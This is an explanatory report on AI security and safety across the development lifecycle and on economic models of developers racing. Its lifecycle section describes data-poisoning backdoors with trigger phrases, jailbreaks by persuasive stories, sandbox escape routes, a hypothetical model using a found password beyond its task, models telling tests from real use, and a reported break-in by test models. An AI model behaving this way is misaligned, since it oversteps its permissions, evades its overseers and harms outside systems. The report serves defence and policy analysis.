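# Security and Safety Duties Across the AI Development Lifecycle

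## How an AI model is built and where exploitable gaps appear

A general-purpose AI model is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, such as answering questions, writing computer code or operating other programs. The organisation that trains the model is its developer. An exploitable gap is a weakness in the model, or in the systems around it, that lets a person or a model cause harm the developer meant to prevent. Security and safety duties require developers to look for these gaps and fix them. The duties can apply at any stage of a model's lifecycle: planning, data collection, training, testing, internal use, release, updating and withdrawal.

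Writers divide the AI lifecycle differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to guide, has six stages. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, has five phases. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) has 32 stages because it starts a new one wherever the possible attackers, the exposed material or the means of access change. Eight stages are enough to follow one model from start to finish, though they overlap in practice because developers train, test and train again.

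### From plan to withdrawal

A hypothetical company wants to sell an assistant that can write software and work through long computer tasks by itself. The model is called Heron.

In the planning stage the company decides what Heron is for, which data and how much computing power to buy, and which tools and systems the model may operate. A gap can appear before anyone has written any code, for example if the plan gives Heron the same access to the company's network as a senior engineer because that is quicker than working out what it needs. ETSI tells developers to grant an AI system only the permissions its function requires. Restricting Heron's access takes an afternoon while the plan is still on paper, but much more work a year later, when a dozen internal tools have been built on the assumption of broad access.

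Staff then collect text, images and code, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form the model can learn from. Much of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can poison the data by planting documents for the company to collect. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed in documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though those made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Within the range tested, a bigger dataset did not make the attack less effective. Gibberish is a mild harm, though, and the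 leading commercial models are probably much larger than those in the study. Attackers can also target the software that prepares the data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) gives the example of a compromised code library that truncates text or adds noise to images.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, a program repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections between Heron's processing units. These strengths are numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies them can run Heron without the company's safeguards on access. In post-training, staff train the model further with chosen examples and rewards so that it follows instructions and refuses some of them. The company saves copies of the weights throughout training. If it keeps them on a server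 that hundreds of staff accounts can read, an intruder who takes over one account can copy them. Intruders have a motive to steal the weights because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Ordinary evaluation measures what Heron can do. Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs try to defeat a system's protections. Batzolis and colleagues treat it as a separate stage because it measures how the model holds up under attack. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes red-teaming the whole system at seven stages, from inception to retirement, alongside the narrower testing of the model itself. To see how good Heron is at hacking, the company runs it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from everything else. But the sandbox fetches the software packages it needs through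 a server connected to the internet, which creates a route out of the sandbox.

Before any customer sees Heron, the company's engineers use it to write code and run experiments. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about systems in internal use. The typical gap at this stage is that the model works with a person's credentials. For example, an engineer might ask Heron to speed up a slow job, and Heron might find a stored password and use it to change a system nobody asked it to touch.

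To release the model, the company connects it to a chat interface, web access and filters, then opens it to customers. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download. Release depends heavily on safeguards, measures that prevent or limit harmful use, such as trained refusal, input and output filters, account checks and restricted access. A user discovers that Heron refuses a dangerous request when it is put plainly but answers the same request when it is part of a persuasive story.

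Some months later, the company trains Heron a little more to make it better with spreadsheets, and the persuasive-story problem it had fixed comes back. Batzolis and colleagues point out that updates spread automatically, often without review, so a flaw like this can reach every customer at once.

A model can still pose risks after it is withdrawn, but this stage is easy to neglect because the risk seems to be over. According to Batzolis and colleagues, retired weights may still contain data that an attacker can extract, access keys may still work, and a stranger may register the model's name and publish something else under it.

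### Security, misuse and containment gaps

These gaps fall into three kinds, and the differences matter because a test for one kind will usually miss the others.

A security gap is a weakness that lets an intruder steal, alter or disrupt a model or the systems used to build it. Heron's badly protected storage server is one example. To test it, the company hires people to break in, perhaps starting from an ordinary staff account. Heron does not need to be running during the test. The fix is conventional computer security, with fewer accounts, stronger logins and closer monitoring of large transfers. Training Heron to refuse harmful requests would not help, because a thief can copy the model file without sending Heron any requests.

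The user with the persuasive story has a paid account and doesn't break into any system, so an inspection of the company's network would find no fault. This user exploits a misuse gap, which is a weakness that lets users get harmful help the safeguards should have refused. To find such gaps, testers have to send Heron harmful requests in many different forms and count how many succeed. The fixes are further training, better filters and stricter checks on who may use the riskier functions.

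A containment gap is a weakness that lets a model in training, testing or internal use act on systems outside its permitted scope. Heron may leave its sandbox during a legitimate task because the answer is easier to get outside. A refusal test would miss this because nobody has made a harmful request. Testers need to set tasks that are easier to finish by leaving the sandbox, and monitor the network while Heron works. If it gets out, they can remove the route it used, reduce its permissions and add monitoring that halts it.

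Google's precautions for its Gemini 4 Argon model roughly follow this division. According to Hindustan Times' *AI and cybersecurity weekly*, Google designed the model to refuse to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separately, Google isolated and sealed its test environments before high-risk training or evaluations began.

An intruder can exploit one gap to create another. In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned the examples in a later training step, and the resulting model refused harmful requests unless they came with a trigger phrase. This created a misuse gap that an ordinary refusal test could easily miss, because the test would not contain the phrase. Batzolis and colleagues describe a worse scenario, in which an attacker who controls the company's release software slips in a poisoned model, alters the records so that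 it appears to have passed its evaluation, and switches off the alerts.

### Why a check at release is too late

An intruder can steal Heron's weights as soon as the first useful copy exists, and Heron can reach outside systems as soon as someone runs it with tools. Many proposals for overseeing AI would check a model just before public release, which can be too late to prevent either. ANI's *OpenAI, Hugging Face Boost Security After AI Exploit* (2026) reported that in July 2026, models under internal test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. It now monitors every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

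Some gaps are also very hard to fix by then. ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and that removing it properly could mean repeating months of work. Yet existing rules require little evidence at the early stages. Batzolis and colleagues sorted 33 provisions from three widely used governance frameworks by the stage they apply to. Of the 11 that concern data and model development, 10 guide decisions without requiring evidence, while all 22 that concern later stages require evidence such as documentation, logs or incident reports. Batzolis and colleagues accept that the sorting involves judgement and that other analysts might move some provisions to a neighbouring stage, but the imbalance is large enough to remain even if a fair number were moved.

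The release check has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish a test from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could stay hidden until after release. The check is still necessary because filters, account checks and the interface come together only at that point, so testers cannot attack the finished product any earlier.

### Why a closed gap can reopen

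Developers fix many misuse gaps by training, but further training can undo the fix. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and trained them on 100 harmless examples that contained no refusals. Afterwards, the models gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of the harmful test requests. Their other abilities declined far less; accuracy on a science quiz fell by about 10%.

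Earlier researchers had blamed a few training examples that conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues found that examples chosen at random, or because they conflicted least, did about as much damage. They propose that the model still represents the request as one to refuse, but that the last layers, which turn this internal signal into a refusal, are easily disturbed. Two results fit this explanation. After the harmless training, the refusal signal still rises in the middle layers, but a competing signal for compliance now outweighs it there. A few safety examples also bring the refusals back, which would be odd if the training had erased them. A developer who notices the damage can therefore repair it with little extra training, and mixing refusals into every update would presumably limit the damage in the first place.

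Commercial models show signs of the same problem. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers in 8.19% of comparable attempts, against 2.72% for its predecessor Fable 5, though the later tests used a different attacking model, which may account for part of the rise. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic maintains its safeguards are as strong as before. Both statements can be true if the requests it stopped blocking were harmless, but only fresh tests can settle this. The code that models write can also get worse from one version to the next. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never introduced one common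 arithmetic flaw, while its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more than any other current model in the comparison.

ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new model and test it again. It is hard to decide which updates count as major, since 100 harmless examples were enough to do the damage in Guo and colleagues' experiments. A repeat test also has to go beyond the exact request that exposed the original flaw. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a patch may remove a visible behaviour, only for it to return when someone rewords the request or trains the model further.

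Past failures also make useful tests. OpenAI built a simulation of the summer's break-in and used it in training a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). But a model trained on one scenario may improve only on that scenario, so a developer would want to reserve other versions of it for testing.

### Evidence that a gap is closed

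A developer who claims to have closed a gap owes others assurance, meaning evidence and argument that justify confidence that the developer has met a stated requirement. A safety case is one structured way of presenting it. Assurance almost never proves that a system is safe. Residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards and fixes, does not fall to zero, and ETSI states that AI systems keep a higher level of it despite controls. Somebody therefore has to decide how much is acceptable. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers following the European Union's voluntary code choose that level themselves in advance, then repeat the cycle of assessment and repair until they reach it.

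Evidence that a gap has been closed varies greatly in quality. Testers can show fairly directly that a known network route no longer works. For refusals, they can report only a success rate over some number of attempts. The evidence is weakest for poisoned data, because a search can find known triggers but cannot rule out unknown ones.

| Stage | Typical gap | Kind | Evidence that would support calling it closed |
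|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The model will have wider permissions than its work needs | Containment | A reason on file for every permission; trials in which all other actions fail |
| Data collection | Planted documents enter the training data | Security | Source and date for each item; searches for suspicious patterns (partial evidence only) |
| Training | An intruder can copy the weights | Security | Independent testers with a staff account fail to reach the weights; complete access logs |
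| Testing | The sandbox has a route to the internet | Containment | Connection attempts by testers and by the model all fail; outside monitoring confirms it |
| Internal use | The model uses staff credentials beyond its task | Containment | Logs of every tool action; decoy passwords that raise an alarm; a rehearsed shutdown |
| Release | Users can get round the safeguards | Misuse | Red-team success rate on the finished product, below a limit set beforehand |
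| Updating | An old flaw returns | Misuse | Old attacks, reworded attacks and new ones, run on both versions |
| Withdrawal | Old weights or access keys remain usable | Security | A deletion record for every known copy; retired keys fail when testers try them |

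## Why competing developers spend too little on safety

Gathering evidence that a gap is closed takes staff, computing power and, above all, time. A developer can weigh the delay against the harm it prevents, but if it has rivals, it must also consider what they will do in the meantime. In several economic models, competitors take more risk than they would choose together. In most of these models, "too little" means less caution than the developers themselves would want if one rule bound them all, a standard that leaves out harm to the rest of the world.

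### Trading caution for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Taking more precautions therefore makes a team less likely to win, and only the winner's precautions directly affect the risk of disaster.

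How far a team will cut its precautions depends partly on how much it minds losing, represented in the model by enmity, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team cuts safety until the added risk of disaster from a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', they all choose a safety level of μ/(e × n), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the range of capability between the weakest possible team and the strongest. A large μ makes the race safer because capability then decides the winner and cutting precautions gains little.

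When μ and e are both 1, two teams settle at a safety level of one half, so the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level drops to one fifth and the probability of disaster rises to 80%.

Less obviously, knowing more about capabilities raises the risk. With the same settings, two teams face a two-in-three chance of disaster if they know their own capabilities, or everyone's, and a one-in-two chance if they know neither. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to drop precautions, while a team that can't tell where it stands has less reason to take that risk. More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

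In this model a disaster cannot be undone, whereas most software faults can be fixed after release. The economists Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang called the resulting commercial habit "sell first, fix later". A carmaker that discovers a fault has to repair every car, but a software company can write one patch and send it to all its customers at almost no extra cost. The more customers it expects, the more it makes sense to release early with more bugs and fix them later. This approach is often reasonable for a word processor, and it can suit an AI developer whose filter misses some rude jokes, but a patch cannot undo the theft of model weights.

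### The price of one month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a developer will accept it. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. N developers go through this period at the same time, and each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for building stronger models. A larger share gets the developer to the end sooner. In the baseline, it also raises the danger, because the developer reaches each new level of capability having done less safety research. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them stood to gain.

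Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is the constant 2.718. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. If cumulative hazard falls by 0.01, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by about 1% of its current value, say from 50% to 50.5%. A developer's expected reward rises in the same proportion, so the benefit of added safety can be compared with what the developer loses by waiting.

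Call the amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard V, the value of a month.

Start with a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing developer at once. If the rule delays them all by a month, the whole of V counts as a benefit. The cost is that they collect their rewards a month later, and a later reward is worth less, by a discount rate of r per month. Nobody gains or loses ground on anybody else. The rule therefore accepts the month if

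V ≥ r.

If one developer waits alone, its delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by only V/N, because it runs one of the N projects that create the danger. It bears the full loss from discounting, r. It also loses ground to its rivals, a loss that takes a little more work to calculate.

At the end of the takeoff period, every surviving developer keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins commercial leadership, a prize worth Π. Each month by which a developer arrives ahead of a given rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival to the prize by e^κ, so κ (kappa) measures how strongly the market rewards a head start. When N developers are level, each wins with probability 1/N, and slipping by a month lowers that probability by about κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by the developer's whole expected reward, Π/N + B, gives a loss of about κ(N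 − 1)π/N of the reward, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain.

The lone developer therefore accepts the month only if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing developer's test:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan's baseline has three developers (N = 3), a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. A one-month delay cuts a developer's chance of the prize from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which lowers its expected reward by 2.5%. Discounting lowers it by another 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%. The developer counts only a third of the hazard reduction, so the whole reduction must be three times that total, or 8.25% (which Gan rounds to 8.3%), to justify the delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

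The difference has two sources. Part of the danger created by a developer's speed falls on others, and the developer leaves that part out of its calculation. This hazard externality turns r into Nr and adds 0.5 percentage points. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5.

Suppose the company building Heron has two rivals, and each of the three could spend an extra month on testing. If all of them did, cumulative hazard would fall by 0.03, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 74.2%. Under a rule binding all three, the month would be justified, since the 3% benefit is twelve times the 0.25% required. But if Heron's company decides alone, it weighs a 1% benefit against a 2.75% loss and skips the extra testing. Its rivals reason the same way and skip it too, although all three would be better off if they all tested.

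Heron's company would take the extra month of testing if either the contest or the hazard externality were missing. If speed did not affect who won the prize, the condition for testing would be V ≥ Nr, a threshold of 0.75%. If the company had to count all the hazard its own research created, the threshold would be 2.75%, which the extra testing would just meet.

| Who decides, and what they count | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Takes a month worth 3%? | Computing power spent on stronger models | Probability of catastrophe |
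|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule | 0.25% | Yes | 0.06% | 6% |
| Separate developers, with no reward for speed | 0.75% | Yes | 0.33% | 12% |
| Separate developers, each counting all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | Yes | 3.1% | 33% |
| Racing developers | 8.25% | No | 50% | 75% |

Racing developers finish the takeoff period in 18 months. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and research on stronger models nearly stops while safety research continues. A government is unlikely to impose anything so drastic, so Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays the finish by no more than a year. Under that rule, developers still put 7.7% of their computing power into stronger models and finish in 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

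The contest and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects, so the risk can't be divided exactly between them. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if it is done after removing the hazard externality.

Adding a rival makes each developer less willing to wait, because it has one more competitor to take the prize from and counts a smaller fraction of the total danger. With two developers, each will wait a month only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least 5.0%, and the race has a 53% probability of catastrophe. With four, the required reduction rises to 10.6%, the developers put as much computing power as they can into stronger models, and the probability of catastrophe reaches 81%.

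These figures are based on the assumption that adding a developer divides the same danger among more projects. Gan also tries the more natural assumption that each new project brings its own danger. Under this assumption, individual developers may slow down as rivals join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

In the model, if every developer published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, because each developer's work would advance the whole industry equally. Both forces would then disappear, and developers would slow to the pace the common rule would set. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and their research also reaches foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

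### How much to believe the numbers

Gan presents the baseline as a scenario, taking the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chooses κ by assuming that racing developers devote half their computing power to stronger models and finding the value that would make them do so, rather than by using market data. Citing the result as evidence that developers race, or that they race because of the prize, would therefore be circular. The calculation shows only that, if the other inputs are accepted, impatience and shared danger alone cannot explain a race that fast, because together they account for a threshold of 0.75% when the assumed race needs 8.3%.

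The results depend a good deal on the assumed danger. If full-speed development carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, a 1.7% reduction is enough in Gan's refitted model to make a racing developer wait a month. Heron's company would then do its extra testing after all. Racing is still much more dangerous than the common rule, at 25% against 3.8%, but on average the contest now explains less than half of the gap. Below about 11.8%, the model produces a fast race even without a prize, because developers who count only a third of a small danger have little reason to wait.

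That last case deserves more attention than the baseline because many people in the field think the danger is small. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Those answers don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a developer could neglect safety even without a strong desire to lead.

The model also fixes safety effort at 5% of computing power, so it explains why developers allow too little time for safety, but not how much of their budget they would choose to spend on it. Gan had little choice but to fix this share, because income from customers doesn't count towards a developer's reward in the model. Developers free to choose would therefore move all the computers that serve customers to safety research, which no real company would do.

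In the model, delay has value only because developers learn something during it. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Without that learning, waiting only prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. A duty to wait therefore has little value unless the developer must also find or fix something during the delay.

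Finally, Gan's common rule maximises only the developers' combined reward. It leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, which makes it too lax, and the benefits the public would miss while better models were delayed, which makes it too strict. For the kind of catastrophe Gan models, the first omission is presumably much larger.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, a choice that Gan leaves out. The firms are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the AGI that eventually arrives is more dangerous. Gan's model leads to a similar warning about crowded races by a different route, since each of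 its developers keeps its own computers when a rival joins.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk depending on whether the market is above or below that size. A government that gives developers computing power to help them be careful could therefore increase the risk. In some conditions, mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor could reduce it.

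### Rivals who can respond to each other

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once and never react to one another. Real companies watch their rivals closely, and this could help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that is slower than a firm's top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, and the risk can grow as the gap widens.

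When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable because a firm does better by pausing, so the firms restrain themselves without a regulator. The leader moves ahead by a chosen distance, then pauses until either safety knowledge or the other firm catches up. If the firms are level and not too far ahead of safety knowledge, both pause.

When risk is intermediate, firms may either race or pace. Each firm does best by matching its rival, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. A common rule might help a lot here, even with modest penalties, by giving both firms a reason to expect restraint. Faster safety research also favours pacing, but a race remains possible even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

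This picture is more hopeful than Gan's, and it casts doubt on Gan's baseline, since two firms facing a 75% chance of losing everything might well slow down if they could see each other doing it. But Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, and restraint is probably easier to sustain between two than among five. The firms in their model also care about disaster only because it ends their profits. They would give little weight to an accident that killed strangers but left the industry in business, and they would race if they expected only accidents of that kind.

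Restraint also depends on firms knowing what capabilities their rivals have. When firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hide new capabilities for a time after building them, one firm can gain a lead before the other notices, which makes cheating more attractive. Developers can already hide capabilities this way because they use models internally before release.

Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because their game works differently. In theirs, each team chooses its precautions once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut them. In the other game, firms can adjust their speed repeatedly, so they can respond to a rival that breaks away, and the prospect of that response discourages breaking away. This second game looks more like the present industry, where the same few companies release models every few months. But what they disclose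 still matters. A regulator could let developers verify that a rival is keeping to a testing period without publishing exactly how far ahead it is.

### People playing a race game

There is little direct evidence about how anyone behaves in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a simplified version. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback, which could happen only if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

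The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. They had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference between the two groups. A second prediction, that people's general taste for risk would explain their choices, also failed. Players often chose unsafe development even when it could bring a 90% risk of a setback.

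Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one, with odds 1.8 to 1.9 times as high (converted from the coefficients of 0.61 and 0.64 in the two fullest analyses). Players who started with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

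The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, players made fewer unsafe choices the further ahead they were, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The experimenters looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated with the new predictions registered in advance.

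These results may carry over to firms only in part. The experiment cannot show that competition makes people less safe, because it had no comparison group of people playing alone. It also left out the hazard externality, since an unsafe player endangered nobody else. Unlike the participants, firms have lawyers, boards and insurers, decide over months instead of minutes, and could lose billions in an accident. They also rarely see a rival's safety decisions as clearly as the players did. A company may see only that a competitor released a model early, and have to guess why.

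Still, it seems plausible that executives copy corner-cutting they observe, and the experiment somewhat supports this. It fits the intermediate case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restraint lasts only while each side expects it from the other. Developers' past behavior when safety work delayed them is better evidence than any laboratory game.

### When customers pay for safety

Customers will pay a developer more for reducing many everyday faults, but all these models assume that safety slows the developer down and earns it nothing from customers. A company that buys access to an AI model loses money when the model insults its customers or gives them bad advice, so it will pay more for one that does so less often. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes this willingness to pay in an economic model with one developer and several competing firms that use its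 product.

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot saves them labour, but it sometimes gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which harms the agency's reputation. The developer first decides how much to invest in making the model safer. Each agency then bargains with the developer over an access fee, adds its own safety training if it wishes, and competes with the other agencies for customers.

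A safer AI model saves the agencies money, and the developer gets part of those savings by bargaining for a higher fee. This gives it a reason to invest in safety even though, in the basic version of the economic model, it faces no legal liability or reputational harm. The return grows with the number of agencies it serves, because one round of safety training improves the product for all of them.

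Competition among the agencies generally makes them invest more than would maximise their combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others, which benefits that agency but not the industry as a whole. By Tsoy's formulas, if five agencies sell fairly similar holidays (0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1), a cut in one agency's costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry. With only two agencies, the ratio is about 1.3.

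The same incentive drives the race in Gan's model. In both models, firms spend more than is best for the industry on whatever takes business from their rivals. Gan's developers win business by reaching the market early, while Tsoy's agencies win it by having fewer accidents. Competition can therefore raise or lower safety spending, and much depends on whether buyers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one and suffer when they choose badly.

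Even so, the developer fares worse than the agencies in Tsoy's model. It bears the whole cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. The agencies together would pay more for a safer model, but each bargains separately, and nobody collects the extra money. Fiercer competition doesn't always increase safety, because it also shrinks the agencies' profits, which can reduce the total that the developer and the agencies invest.

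Tsoy's assumptions explain some of the disagreement with the race models. In Tsoy's model, no agency can use AI to drive the others out of business, and no developer wins a prize for reaching a milestone first. When Tsoy extends the model to several developers, fees fall but investment in safety stays the same, whereas in Gan's model the number of developers matters a great deal. The extension assumes that agencies find it costly to switch, and it still leaves out the deadline pressure that makes extra rivals dangerous in a race.

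The model also deliberately excludes catastrophic risk. It covers smaller accidents that become rarer with more safety training and whose cost falls on the firm using the AI, either directly or through fines. Shifting an existing liability from the agencies to the developer has no effect in the model, because the developer raises its fees. New liability can make firms account for harm to outsiders, and it raises investment if safety work can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost mainly reduces profits and may reduce investment.

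This leaves harms to people who aren't customers. Gaps in safeguards against misuse are the clearest example, because a customer who gets help with a cyberattack is satisfied while someone else is harmed. Market pressure may even discourage stricter refusals, since they also annoy customers with innocent requests.

How much a containment gap hurts the developer depends on whose systems the model reaches. If the model deletes a customer's files, the customer will complain and may leave. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they damaged a company outside the test. OpenAI's reputation presumably suffered too, but only because the break-in became known.

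A developer has a much stronger self-interest in security than in safety, since a thief could use its model weights to compete with it. But the thief could also use them to attack other people, and a developer that set its security budget by what the weights are worth to the business would ignore the harm to those people.

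## What developers have done when safety work cost them time

The race models predict that a developer will drop a precaution if taking it means losing ground to rivals who don't. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave almost exactly that reason for withdrawing a promise in February 2026. The company had promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Yet later in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both halted important work for safety reasons, although no rule made their rivals stop too.

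### Promises that depend on rivals

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, so no rival had forced it to choose when it gave up its promise to pause.

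Competition was only part of the explanation. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the thresholds meant to trigger stricter safeguards. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Some safeguards planned for later models might also be impossible for any single company to implement. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, and it deserves some credit for dropping the promise openly instead.

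The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or sharply speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait in a close race if even one rival is careless, which is when a pause would most hurt its competitive position. Anthropic added in April that it may pause in other circumstances, but this commitment is so loose that an outsider could hardly show Anthropic had broken it.

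The change affected future precautions more than present ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. However, Anthropic turned one demanding security standard, Security Level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

People disagree about how firm the old promise was. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who favoured more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic's board can approve changes to the policy after consulting the company's oversight trust, and the company has revised it four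 times since February.

Under OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, the company has been able to adjust its own requirements since April 2025 if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

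The clause is probably still in force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI used it in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, to classify its Astra model as the first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. In August OpenAI had announced plans to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

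In late July, OpenAI closed its Preparedness team, which assessed extreme AI risks, and divided the work among other teams, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). OpenAI may still do as much safety work as before, but no single team now handles everything Preparedness did.

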